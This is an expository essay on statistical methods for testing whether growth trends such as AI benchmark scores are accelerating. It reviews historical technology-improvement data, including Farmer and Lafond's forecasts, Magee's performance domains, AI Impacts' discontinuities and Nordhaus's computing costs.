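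Those beliefs matter a lot when the series is short. In the borderline case above, the estimate of c is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. If the researcher expects c to be within a few tenths of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the data favor the quadratic by about 2.2 to 1. If the researcher allows for very large accelerations and decelerations, with a standard deviation of 2, the same data favor the exponential by about 2.7 to 1. The p-value is about 0.05 in both cases. Bayesian comparison can also combine forecasts from several curves, weighted by each curve's probability, which is useful when the curves fit equally well and then diverge. But two forecasters with very different initial beliefs will usually still disagree after seeing 20 data points.

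### Predicting later data

Nagy and colleagues warn that fits to past data are unreliable guides to the future, even when extra constants are penalized. An out-of-sample test addresses this by fitting a curve to early data and scoring its predictions of later data. Farmer and Lafond tested their random-walk forecasts this way.

Epoch AI's version uses an expanding window. It fits each curve to an initial stretch of at least four or five data points and predicts all the later ones. It then adds the next observation to the window and repeats the process until the data run out. At each step it calculates the typical size of the prediction error for the next point alone and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Epoch AI chose the six-month error as its main measure in advance, so the results could not influence that choice.

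The method can compare curves when neither is a special case of the other, and it penalizes overfitting without an explicit formula. It can also favor a simple curve over the true one, because a curve with more constants follows noise more closely. A curve with three constants fitted to five points can give wildly wrong forecasts. Even with 20 points and independent errors, the exponential will forecast better on average than the quadratic whenever the true c is less than one standard error from zero. In the three-year example, doubling times could be shrinking from 7.7 months to 4.9, and the exponential would still forecast about as well as the correct formula. A win for the exponential therefore means that the bend is too small to help with forecasts at that horizon. The bend may still matter a great deal over five years.

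The forecasts are also less independent than their number suggests, because consecutive windows share most of their data and one surprising model release can cause errors in many forecasts at once. Epoch AI's test on METR's time horizons begins its forecasts in January 2024, and the study appeared in April 2026, so the test covers only four separate six-month periods. To check how much its rankings depended on single results, Epoch AI dropped one observation at a time and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these trials joined the set of best-performing fits. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

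### Searching for a break date

A piecewise exponential needs a break date. If the researcher knows the date for reasons unrelated to the data, the Chow test applies. It fits the trend with and without a break at that date and calculates

F = [(S₀ − S₁) / q] / [S₁ / (n − m)]

where S₀ and S₁ are the sums of squared errors without and with the break, q is the number of constants that may change, and m is the total number of constants in the model with the break. A large F is evidence of a break, and standard tables give the threshold.

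In practice, researchers usually choose a break date because the plot seems to bend there. That amounts to testing every date and keeping the best, and the largest of many F values will be high even when there is no break. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, measured this effect using 158 quarters of postwar US data. He generated 1,000 artificial series without a break from each of two models, one with shocks that fade and one with permanent shocks, and searched each series for its best break date. At the usual 5 percent threshold of 3.1, he found a false break in 98 percent of the series with fading shocks and practically all of those with permanent shocks.

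The standard threshold was too low because it did not account for the correlation between errors or the search over break dates. In Christiano's simulations, the correct threshold was 5.5 for a date in the middle of the sample chosen without looking at the data, and 10.2 after allowing for a search over all dates. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, for a break in 1950. According to the standard table, a value that high would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time, but with a full search it would occur more than 40 percent of the time.

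Restricting the search to a plausible period reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Even when Christiano searched just the six years from 1973 to 1978, around the first oil shock, the nominal 5 percent test had a false-alarm rate of around 20 percent. He also pointed out that a researcher who tests a single date may have taken it from someone who had examined all the data. In AI, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 gives an outside reason to test for a break in that year, but the date is independent of the data only if researchers would have chosen it without seeing scores jump.

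The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the corrected test. The researcher calculates the test statistic for every candidate date and compares the largest with thresholds that allow for the search. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends excluding candidate dates in the first and last 15 percent of the sample, because estimates from so few points are misleading. In a three-year series this excludes the most recent five months, so the test has little power to detect a very recent speed-up, the kind that matters most to forecasters. Andrews later published a separate test for the end of the sample, which compares the errors in the last few observations with those in every earlier stretch of the same length, but a series of 20 points has few such stretches.

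Even the corrected thresholds are too lenient in small samples. Hansen tested a model of US economic growth with seven constants on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. His largest test statistic for a break was 27, just above Andrews's 1 percent threshold of 26.7 and far above the ordinary one of 18.5. When he simulated data with no break, a value this high occurred about 11 percent of the time. He had about 200 observations, roughly ten times as many as in a typical AI series.

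The date of a break is often uncertain too. For the same model, Hansen's best estimate was the end of 1980. One standard method gave a 90 percent confidence interval of about three years, but another, designed for small and moderate breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, the end of the data.

Bai and Perron's *Computation and Analysis of Multiple Structural-Change Models* gives an efficient way to find the best set of break dates in a series that may have changed pace more than once, along with tests for how many breaks the data support. The method handles abrupt changes well but is less suited to telling several of them from one gradual acceleration, because enough short straight lines will closely fit any curve.

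A broken trend and a random walk can also be mistaken for each other. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) lists tests that distinguish them as one of the field's three major innovations. Pierre Perron argued that apparently permanent shocks to the US economy came from a single break in an otherwise steady trend. When Christiano accounted for the choice of break date, he could no longer reject the random walk.

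Simulation solves the problem in all these cases. A researcher generates many artificial series from the null curve and a realistic noise model, then runs the whole procedure on each one, including the search for a date. The p-value is the share of artificial series that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. Nagy and colleagues used a simpler method to test their two-piece exponentials, counting the break date as one extra constant. This is only a rough allowance, because the trend has no break under the null, so the break date is undefined there and standard chi-square theory does not apply.

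### Start dates, frontier series and release frequency

The choice of data can create a bend in a growth curve. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments." The ends of a series matter most, because with 20 evenly spaced points, the first and last together supply 37 percent of the information about a quadratic bend. If the oldest model's score is double its true value, the estimate of c in the three-year example rises by 0.1, or one standard error. Old models are also the hardest to measure accurately, because they succeed at few of the tasks in a modern test. A researcher can guard against this by repeating the analysis from several start dates.

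For some formulas, the start date changes the shape of the curve. Epoch AI measures time from the first observation in each series. Moving that start date changes the log-augmented curve because of its ln t term, but it doesn't affect a quadratic, since the other constants absorb the shift.

A frontier series is also biased upward because it keeps the luckiest measurements. Suppose ten models are equally able and each is measured with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.3 in natural logs. The best of the ten scores averages about 1.6 times the true level, whereas a single model's score has no upward bias in logs. If developers release one model per quarter at the start of the period and ten per quarter at the end, the frontier gains that factor of 1.6 with no improvement in the technology. If the number of releases grows mainly toward the end, the false gain comes late and bends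 the curve upward.

Release frequency also affects a series that carries the best score forward from day to day. Such a series is a staircase below the true trend, and the gap is larger when the steps are longer. If performance doubles every six months and the interval between releases falls from six months to one, the average lag falls from three months to half a month. This alone raises the later part of the series by about a third relative to the earlier part. Epoch AI therefore prepared its data in four ways:

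- record-setting models only, dated by release
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
- the best score available on each day
- a daily series that rises steadily between records

The last of these removes the staircase, though it still depends on which models set the records.

Using daily values can also make a fit look more precise than it is. Three years contain about 1,100 days, but if only 20 models set records in that time, the daily series contains no more information than those 20 scores. Treating the days as independent would make the standard error about seven times too small. Epoch AI checked the stability of its daily-series results by removing blocks of consecutive days amounting to 10 percent of the data, since dropping a single day would change almost nothing.

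The choice of which series to test can also bias the result. If ten unrelated series all grow exponentially, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will show significant curvature at the 5 percent level. The figure will differ for AI benchmarks, which are related because the same models are tested on them, but a researcher who tests many and publishes only the one that shows curvature has the same problem. Reporting every series tested guards against this. Another bias is harder to avoid, because a benchmark often attracts attention when scores on it have just risen quickly. Testing those same scores uses the surge twice, once to choose the series and once as evidence of acceleration. Testing only results that arrive after the choice avoids this.

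## What records of past technologies show

Whether a bend in an AI series is unusual depends partly on how older technologies have behaved. In two main collections, researchers have measured the progress of about 90 technologies well enough to estimate a growth rate. They have also used patent records to predict rates for well over a thousand more.

### The collections

The Performance Curve Database tracks unit costs. Béla Nagy and collaborators built it at the Santa Fe Institute from data in research articles, government reports and market studies. They included every series that had a unit with a consistent meaning over time and at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data.

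Farmer and Lafond added a few datasets, including the cost of DNA sequencing, and removed near-duplicates, which left 66 technologies. They then dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. Lafond and colleagues used 51 of the remaining 53, excluding DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and the electric range, whose production had not grown.

The second collection comes from Christopher Magee's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and covers performance as well as cost. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) analyzes 28 "domains", each combining a function with the scientific principle that achieves it, so magnetic and optical information storage are separate domains. The group gathered 71 metrics, typically performance per dollar or per unit of something else, such as volume. According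 to *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017), a domain's growth rate is similar whichever of these metrics is used. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) provides one series per domain and adds permanent magnets and hybrid corn.

| Collection | Size | What it contains | Selection |
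|---|---|---|---|
| Nagy and colleagues | 62 technologies | Measured unit cost and production, over 10 to 39 years | Available data with no missing years |
| Farmer and Lafond | 66 technologies, 53 used | Measured unit cost | Only those with a significant fall in cost |
| Lafond and colleagues | 51 technologies | Measured unit cost and production | The 53 above, minus two |
| Magee and colleagues | 28 domains, 71 metrics | Measured performance | Long series from credible sources |
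| Triulzi and Magee | 30 domains | Measured performance, one series each | The 28 above, plus two |
| *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* | 1,757 domains | Growth rates predicted from patents | Patent groups with at least 100 members |

The first three collections largely overlap with one another, as do the next two. Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies and the 30 domains add up to 96, but at least seven technologies, including solar panels, wind turbines and DNA sequencing, are in both.

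The 1,757 patent-based rates are predictions, and nobody has measured the performance of most of these technologies. To make them, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* sorts about five million US patents from 1976–2015 into domains. It then measures each patent's centrality, meaning how often the patent lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. It compares this with the patent's centrality in 1,000 randomly rewired citation networks, so that old patents or heavily cited fields gain no automatic advantage. The average centrality X of a domain, between 0 and 1, gives the predicted growth rate:

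k = exp(6.22X − 4.97) × a correction factor

The constants come from a regression on the 30 measured domains. A domain whose X is 0.1 higher has a predicted rate about 1.9 times as high.

Individual predictions can be far off. Triulzi and Magee list measured rates beside predictions from a slightly different version of the method. The predicted rate for electronic computation is 1.02, but the measured rate is 0.33. For optical communication, the predicted rate is 0.375 and the measured rate is 0.651.

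### The spread of improvement rates

Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, report improvement rates of 3.1 to 65 percent a year across the 28 domains. These rates are slopes of the natural log of performance over time, so the top rate of 0.651 means an increase of 92 percent a year.

The next table gives examples from Triulzi and Magee's data. Triulzi and Magee fit each line only to record-breaking results, and use only the records since 1976 where a series is long enough. R² is the share of the variation in log performance that the straight line explains.

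| Technology and measure | Period | Data points | Slope k | Yearly increase | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical communication, capacity × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 | 13 | 0.651 | 92% | 13 months | 0.93 |
| Processors, transistors per chip | 1972–2006 | 12 | 0.363 | 44% | 23 months | 0.97 |
| Genome sequencing, base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 | 7 | 0.293 | 34% | 2.4 years | 0.91 |
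| Solar panels, watts per dollar | 1968–2009 | 35 | 0.095 | 10% | 7.3 years | 0.94 |
| Superconductors, critical temperature | 1970–1995 | 7 | 0.095 | 10% | 7.3 years | 0.73 |
| Batteries, energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 13 | 0.070 | 7% | 9.9 years | 0.95 |
| Electric motors, power per kilogram | 1881–1993 | 11 | 0.031 | 3% | 22 years | 0.84 |

The median slope of the 30 domains is about 0.15, which means performance doubles every 4.7 years. Performance doubles in two years or less in eight domains, and in none does it double within a year. Hybrid corn is the slowest, and its yield would take 58 years to double.

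Unit costs mostly improve more slowly. The median slope of Farmer and Lafond's 53 cost series is about 0.07, so a typical cost halves in about ten years. Only five (transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) have slopes above about 0.12. DNA sequencing is the fastest-improving technology in either collection, with a slope of 0.84, which means its cost halved about every ten months.

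The patent-based predictions are distributed similarly, with many slow domains and a long tail of fast ones. More than 60 percent have slopes below 0.125. Only 201 domains, or 11 percent, exceed 0.365, the approximate rate for computer chips. The highest predicted slope, 2.288, is for software that manages computer networks. The paper describes this as 228.8 percent a year, but a slope of 2.288 means that performance grows almost tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months.

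The 20 fastest predicted rates all involve software, but the 30 measured domains include no software. The highest predicted rate is 3.5 times the fastest rate in the regression that produced it. The predictions are therefore weak evidence that older software improved as fast as AI.

### How well a constant rate fits

A constant growth rate seems to fit most of these series well. R² in Triulzi and Magee's table ranges from 0.73 to 0.99, with a median of about 0.93. Magee and colleagues report good fits of log performance against time in all 28 domains. When they used the number of patents instead of time, fewer than half of the domains fit as well.

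But R² is a weak test of whether growth is accelerating, because a straight line fits almost any steady rise well. If a technology's growth rate climbs evenly and doubles over the period, a straight line fitted to noise-free data has an R² of 0.99. If the rate increases fivefold, R² is 0.97.

The highest known temperature of superconduction rose by about 0.4 degrees a year until a new family of materials appeared in 1986, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. Triulzi and Magee fit one constant slope of 0.095 to both periods, and this fit has the lowest R² of their 30.

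Progress in DNA sequencing may also have sped up. The seven records from 1970 to 2004 imply that value for money doubled every 2.4 years, whereas Farmer and Lafond's 13 yearly costs, starting in 2001, imply that costs halved every ten months. The two series use different sources, so the size of the change is uncertain, but each looks like steady exponential improvement on its own.

### Farmer and Lafond's forecasts

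A better test of a constant rate is whether it predicts later data. For each of 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from every possible past date, using only earlier data, and compared them with what happened. This out-of-sample test is called hindcasting. Their model is a random walk with drift, in which the log cost y changes in year t by an average yearly step μ plus a random shock n(t).

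The forecaster sees the last m yearly steps and estimates the average step as

μ̂ = (y(t) − y(t−m)) / m

which depends only on the first and last values. The forecast for τ years ahead is y(t) + μ̂τ, and its error is

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

The first part comes from misjudging the average step, a mistake that repeats every year. The second is the sum of the shocks that arrive after the forecast. If K is the standard deviation of one shock, μ̂ typically misses μ by K/√m. The two parts are independent, so

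variance of the error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

With m = 5, the typical error is 1.1K one year ahead, 3.2K five years ahead and 10K twenty years ahead. A longer history reduces the second term but not the first, because future shocks cannot be predicted from past data.

Only K in this formula depends on the technology, so dividing each error by K · √(τ + τ²/m) puts a one-year forecast for beer and a twenty-year forecast for primary aluminum on the same scale. If the model is right, the rescaled errors all follow Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Its tails are fatter than the normal curve's because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same m steps.

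Farmer and Lafond chose m = 5 so that even short series would produce many forecasts. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice the predicted size.

To account for the excess, they let part of each shock carry over into the next year, replacing n(t) with v(t) + θ · v(t−1). K is still the standard deviation of a yearly step around its average. The variance of the error becomes

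K² · [−2θ + (1 + θ² + 2θ(m−1)/m) · (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

With θ = 0.63, the formula matched the errors at nearly all of the 20 horizons, and the rescaled errors from all the technologies fell close to the Student curve. Farmer and Lafond then simulated the whole dataset 10,000 times, including the forecasts, to see how large a mismatch chance alone would produce. Between 16 and 21 percent of the simulations fitted the curve worse than the real data did, depending on the measure of fit.

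The weak point is the value of θ. The estimates for individual technologies average only 0.25, and the model was rejected in the simulations that used that value. A value of 0.63 best matches the forecast errors, but real changes in growth rates would also increase those errors, so a high θ could partly reflect such changes.

Other results suggest that growth rates did not drift much. At long horizons, squared errors did not grow faster than the formula allows, as they could have if rates had drifted. Forecasts also improved by roughly the predicted amount as m rose from 4 to 16, whereas drift would have made forecasts that relied on old data worse. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, but widespread acceleration would have made them fall faster.

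### Testing whether a new series has left its trend

Researchers can also use the common distribution to test new data. They estimate μ and K from the early part of a series, forecast the later part, and rescale the error with the formula above. If the result is far out in the tails of the Student curve, the series has departed from its trend by more than the historical technologies usually did. The hindcast errors include the occasional breaks in those technologies' trends.

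Farmer and Lafond apply the formula to solar panels, with 33 yearly steps up to 2013, a slope of 0.10 and K of 0.15. Their central forecast was that the 2030 price would be less than a fifth of the 2013 price. They also estimated about a 5 percent chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

Technologies that improve faster also have noisier progress. Across the 53 technologies, K is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the slope. A technology that has improved with a slope of 0.5 for 20 years, doubling every 17 months, has an expected K of 0.4, and its performance should grow by a factor of about 4.5 over the next three years. With θ = 0.63, performance would have to reach seven times that forecast for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level. This would require the doubling time to fall to about seven months and stay there for all three years. If the series were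 much steadier, with K of 0.1, performance of 1.6 times the forecast would be enough.

Most AI series cover only a few years, so a researcher applying this to AI would have to work with monthly or quarterly steps, but θ = 0.63 comes from yearly data. A significant result also wouldn't show whether progress jumped once or the trend became faster, since both put the later data above the forecast.

### Moore's law against Wright's law

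Researchers can also use hindcasting to compare explanations of progress. Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on their 62 technologies: Moore's law, which uses time; Wright's law, which uses cumulative production; Wright's law with a one-year lag; Goddard's law, which uses annual production; and two combinations, Wright's law with Goddard's and Wright's law with Moore's. The combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. The other five performed much alike, and the differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas.

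Lafond and colleagues found that the two laws performed almost equally well, even though they gave Wright's law the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. In most cases the two laws were wrong in the same direction by similar amounts.

Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, makes almost the same forecasts as Moore's law, which predicts cost from time. One explanation is that cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. If yearly production grows at an average rate g, and that growth varies randomly with variance σ², the variance in the growth of the total is about σ² · tanh(g/2). With growth of 10 percent a year, this is only a twentieth of σ², so cumulative production rises almost as steadily as time passes.

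The database has few episodes in which production suddenly sped up, so it provides little evidence about what happens when developers rapidly increase the resources they put into a technology, as AI companies have done.

### Sudden jumps

Progress can also come in a sudden jump, after which the old pace may or may not resume. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for such jumps in the history of technology and measures each by how many years early it arrived. If a record has been rising by 2 units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

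The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. It found 88 jumps, caused by 63 events, that each equaled at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these jumps, 39 equaled at least a century of progress. Many were in trends so irregular that the jump might have been part of the ordinary pattern. Only ten events produced a jump of a century or more that broke clearly from a well-defined trend, and these jumps were in 12 trends.

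The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it describes its counts as a loose upper bound on how often jumps happen in similar trends. Even so, it found no jump of ten years or more in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network that won a major competition in 2012, cut the error rate.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events:

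- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the SS Great Eastern, an oversized British steamship
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first nonstop transatlantic flight
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missiles
- the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, found in 1987

Some of these jumps happened when a different measure crossed a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until its range reached about 1,600 miles. By then aircraft were far faster than ships, so the crossing record jumped.

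Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress makes them look larger in slow-moving technologies. If a technology doubles in performance every two years, a ten-year jump is a 32-fold improvement, and a hundred-year jump is about a 10¹⁵-fold one. Fast-moving technologies therefore rarely show large discontinuities by this measure, even when they improve abruptly.

Changes in the rate of progress bear more directly on acceleration than jumps do, and Grace thinks they are often the more basic event behind a jump. After the British jet Fairey Delta 2 set the airspeed record in 1956, the record rose by 129 miles per hour a year, compared with 16 before. The doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. Two steady rates, one before the break and one after, would describe each change without continuing acceleration.

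Ship size is the group's clearest example of growth that looked hyperbolic. The tonnage of the British navy's largest warships followed a curve that would have become infinite in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. Grace's impression is that little happened for some time after the predicted date, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship than the Great Eastern.

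### Missing failures and short records

These collections favor technologies that kept improving. Lafond and colleagues warn that their database comes from experience curves in published studies and is not a representative sample. The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, whose price showed no downward trend, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14 percent a year. Leaving out such cases overstates the typical improvement rate, so a fast-improving new technology looks less exceptional than it would if compared with all technologies.

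The same selection makes steady growth look more common than it is. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) presents 11 series with 23 periods of progress, which average 20 years, and 18 plateaus, which often last for decades. AI Impacts identified these periods by eye and chose the examples to illustrate stopping, so they don't show how common it is. But *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* argues that progress flattens for single products or companies, not for a technology as a whole. Its evidence comes largely from collections of performance data in which a technology that stalled early is less likely to appear.

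Keeping only record-breaking results can also hide a plateau. A stalled technology sets no new records, so its data series ends at the last one, and a line fitted to the series leaves out the years that followed.

The end date of a source can have a similar effect. Much of Farmer and Lafond's chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those series stop just before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the price of the raw materials for many of these chemicals.

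Most of the series are also too short to reveal a slow acceleration. Triulzi and Magee's series have a median of about a dozen data points, and those for 3D printing and fuel cells have five each. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 series, only the one for milk has more than 40 yearly values. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computers over longer spans point to super-exponential improvement, and suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less.

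## The long acceleration of information technology

Performance records for computing, data storage and communication run for more than a century, long enough to show a slow acceleration. Nagy and colleagues tested six of these records in the 2011 study that introduced the λ formula, and rejected exponential growth in all six.

### Six measures from Koh and Magee

The records come from a 2006 collection by H. Koh and Christopher Magee, who divided information technology into three functions and gave each a physical measure and a cost measure, with costs in 2004 dollars.

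| Job | Physical measure | Cost measure | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Information per unit of volume | Information per dollar | Punched cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Communication | Kilobits per second | Kilobits per second, per kilometer and dollar | Single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Computation | Million instructions per second (MIPS) | MIPS per dollar | Mechanical calculators, then vacuum-tube, transistor and integrated-circuit computers |

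The measures describe a task rather than a machine, so one series can run from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues kept only record-setting results, which suits data with many gaps because a researcher needs to find only the best machines of each period.

Koh and Magee had fitted a constant rate to each series by ordinary regression. Nagy and colleagues instead estimated λ, using their noise model with persistent errors. The estimate was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so every doubling time was shrinking. Nagy and colleagues also calculated a singularity date for each series, but the standard errors were much too large for the dates to be meaningful.

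Other accelerating curves fitted about as well as the λ curve. In a likelihood ratio test, a two-piece exponential fitted better than a single exponential in all six series. On the Bayesian information criterion, the two-piece curve did better than the λ curve in every series except kilobits per second, and the double exponential did worse than the λ curve in four of the six. The differences were too small to rank the three curves. Nagy and colleagues expected the two-piece curve to forecast badly, because a model that allows one change of trend gives no reason to rule out another.

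The tests probably overstate the evidence somewhat, because the noise model assumes there is no random walk and the two-piece test only roughly accounts for the search for a break date. Still, six independent series would all bend upward by chance only one time in 64. But the six series are not fully independent, since the two measures of each job share many of the same machines, and for three independent series the chance is one in eight.

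Nagy and colleagues also proposed a mechanism in which each record needs many separate advances and arrives when the last of them does. If there are many advances and they arrive at random times, the date of the last one usually follows one of three standard probability distributions. If F(t) is the probability that the last advance has arrived by time t, and the unit cost is −ln F(t), then performance per unit of cost follows the λ formula exactly. A negative λ corresponds to the distribution with a latest possible date, which is the date of the singularity. The mechanism therefore produces a singularity only if every advance is certain to arrive by some deadline.

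### The break around the Second World War

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) uses data on 253 devices to trace the cost of computing over time. It sets the speed of hand calculation to 1, roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Between hand calculation and 2006, the inflation-adjusted price of a given amount of computing power fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

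Nordhaus searched for the most likely break in the trend and found it in 1944, though neighboring years fitted almost as well. He then fitted a line to the natural logarithm of the price and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that. His rates are the slopes of this line.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost (slope) | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6%, not distinguishable from zero | More than a century |
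| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

Only the changes in 1945 and 1985 were clearly significant. Both were accelerations, and slower progress followed each. A smooth accelerating curve through the whole period would miss the slowdown from 1955 to 1985, which Nordhaus could not explain. The 1944 break was found by searching over dates, but a change from almost no progress to a halving every 18 months is far too large to be an artifact of the search.

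Nordhaus had to join several measures of performance end to end, from addition speed to modern benchmarks, and errors could build up at each join. To check, he had a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this measure it was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in his index. Growth estimates over short periods are less reliable. Two benchmarks run on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months gave yearly improvement rates of 24 and 38 percent.

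Steve Jurvetson's warning about choosing segments applies to a table of decades like this one. Nagy and colleagues addressed this problem by fitting a single break at the date that maximized the likelihood, and they did not treat the resulting dates as technological revolutions. Jurvetson favors a smooth curve. On steve.blog he plots the best computation per dollar over about 125 years, a 10¹⁹-fold improvement, and describes the trend as a double exponential. He also writes that computation per dollar doubled every two years over the long run and every year for the past 35 years. The total improvement is about 63 doublings, so if 35 of them came in the last 35 years, the other 28 took 90 years, or 3.2 years each. Two straight lines on a log scale would match those figures as well as a double exponential does.

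### How steady technologies add up to an accelerating total

A total can accelerate when none of its parts does. Let y be the sum of several quantities that each grow exponentially, where quantity i grows at the rate kᵢ and makes up a share sᵢ of the total. The growth rate of the total is the average of the separate rates, weighted by share:

g = Σ sᵢkᵢ

The fast growers gain share, so the average rises. Differentiating y′/y shows how quickly:

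g′ = Σ sᵢkᵢ² − g²

The right-hand side is the variance of the growth rates, again weighted by share. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every part grows at the same rate. A sum of exponentials with different rates therefore curves upward on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose one technology grows 20 percent a year and another 60 percent, and the faster one starts with 1 percent of the total.

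| Year | Share of the faster technology | Yearly growth of the total | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 3.7 years |
| 10 | 15% | 26% | 3.0 years |
| 15 | 43% | 37% | 2.2 years |
| 20 | 76% | 50% | 1.7 years |
| 30 | 98% | 59% | 1.5 years |

The doubling time falls by more than half, although each technology keeps growing at the same rate. The total can never grow faster than 60 percent a year, so the acceleration fades unless a third technology arrives that grows even faster. Someone who had data only up to year 20 could easily fit a curve with a singularity.

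A frontier series, which tracks the leading technology instead of the total, also bends upward. If one technology starts at a performance level of 99 and grows 20 percent a year, and another starts at 1 and grows 60 percent a year, the second takes the lead after 16 years and the frontier's growth rate jumps from 20 to 60 percent. As long as every technology grows at a constant rate, only a faster-growing one can overtake the leader, so every change of leader speeds up the frontier. Nordhaus's 1944 break fits this account, since relays and then vacuum tubes were replacing mechanical devices at about that time.

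The account depends on individual technologies improving steadily over long periods, as *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* argues. It also has a precedent in economics. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) modeled two million years of world output both as a sum of exponentials and as a related combination of three growth modes, beginning with hunting.

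Purchases of AI chips show a similar effect over a much shorter period. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on these chips bought about 2.5 times as much performance at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2023. The average grew by 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. Individual chips improved much less. Nvidia's H100 gained 25 percent in performance per inflation-adjusted dollar over the three years, and its successor, the GB200, gained 2 percent in a year. The average jumped because buyers switched to the newer generation.

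The same arithmetic slows progress when a job needs several inputs at once. If one part of a computer gets 60 percent cheaper every year and another only 20 percent, the second part makes up a growing share of the total cost. The total cost then falls more slowly each year, at a rate approaching 20 percent, so performance per dollar also grows more slowly.

### Processors and storage since 2000

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Until about then, a chip's power use depended on its area and not on how many transistors it held, a relationship called Dennard scaling. Once Dennard scaling failed, heat limited clock speeds, and manufacturers added more processing cores to each chip instead. Muehlhauser and Rieber point out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that a clock-speed projection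 in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, taken from a 2002 industry forecast, proved much too high.

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's work on the cost of computing to 2022. They measured central processing units (CPUs) with benchmarks made of real programs, and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips now used to train AI, by their peak arithmetic speed. The next table converts their rates of cost decline into halving times.

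| Period | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 3.7 years |

The 21-year figure is an average over four benchmark scores. On one of them, which measures the speed of a single task that uses decimal arithmetic, costs rose by about 15 percent a year, perhaps because AI and similar work increased demand for such chips. Without that score, CPU costs halved about every eight years. Coyle and Hampton's abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s "but not earlier", yet their results show a statistically significant slowdown after 2005 for three of the four scores.

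The switch from CPUs to GPUs partly offset the slowdown, by an amount that depends on how much computing moved to GPUs. If GPUs did 5 percent of computing by 2022, the combined cost fell between 2015 and 2022 at a rate that would halve it every 16 years. If they did 50 percent, the halving time was 3.6 years.

Another series, Muehlhauser and Rieber's extension of Koh and Magee's data on MIPS per dollar, shows the exponential trend continuing. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, the extended series grew 77 percent a year from 2000 to 2014, compared with an average of about 56 percent a year since 1940. Part of the disagreement with Coyle and Hampton's results may come from the measure, since MIPS counts instructions and their benchmarks time whole programs. In either case, the fast growth did not last. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* compares estimates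 for GPUs and CPUs that include doubling times of 2.3 and 4.4 years for performance per dollar. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that rate for the raw speed of machine-learning chips.

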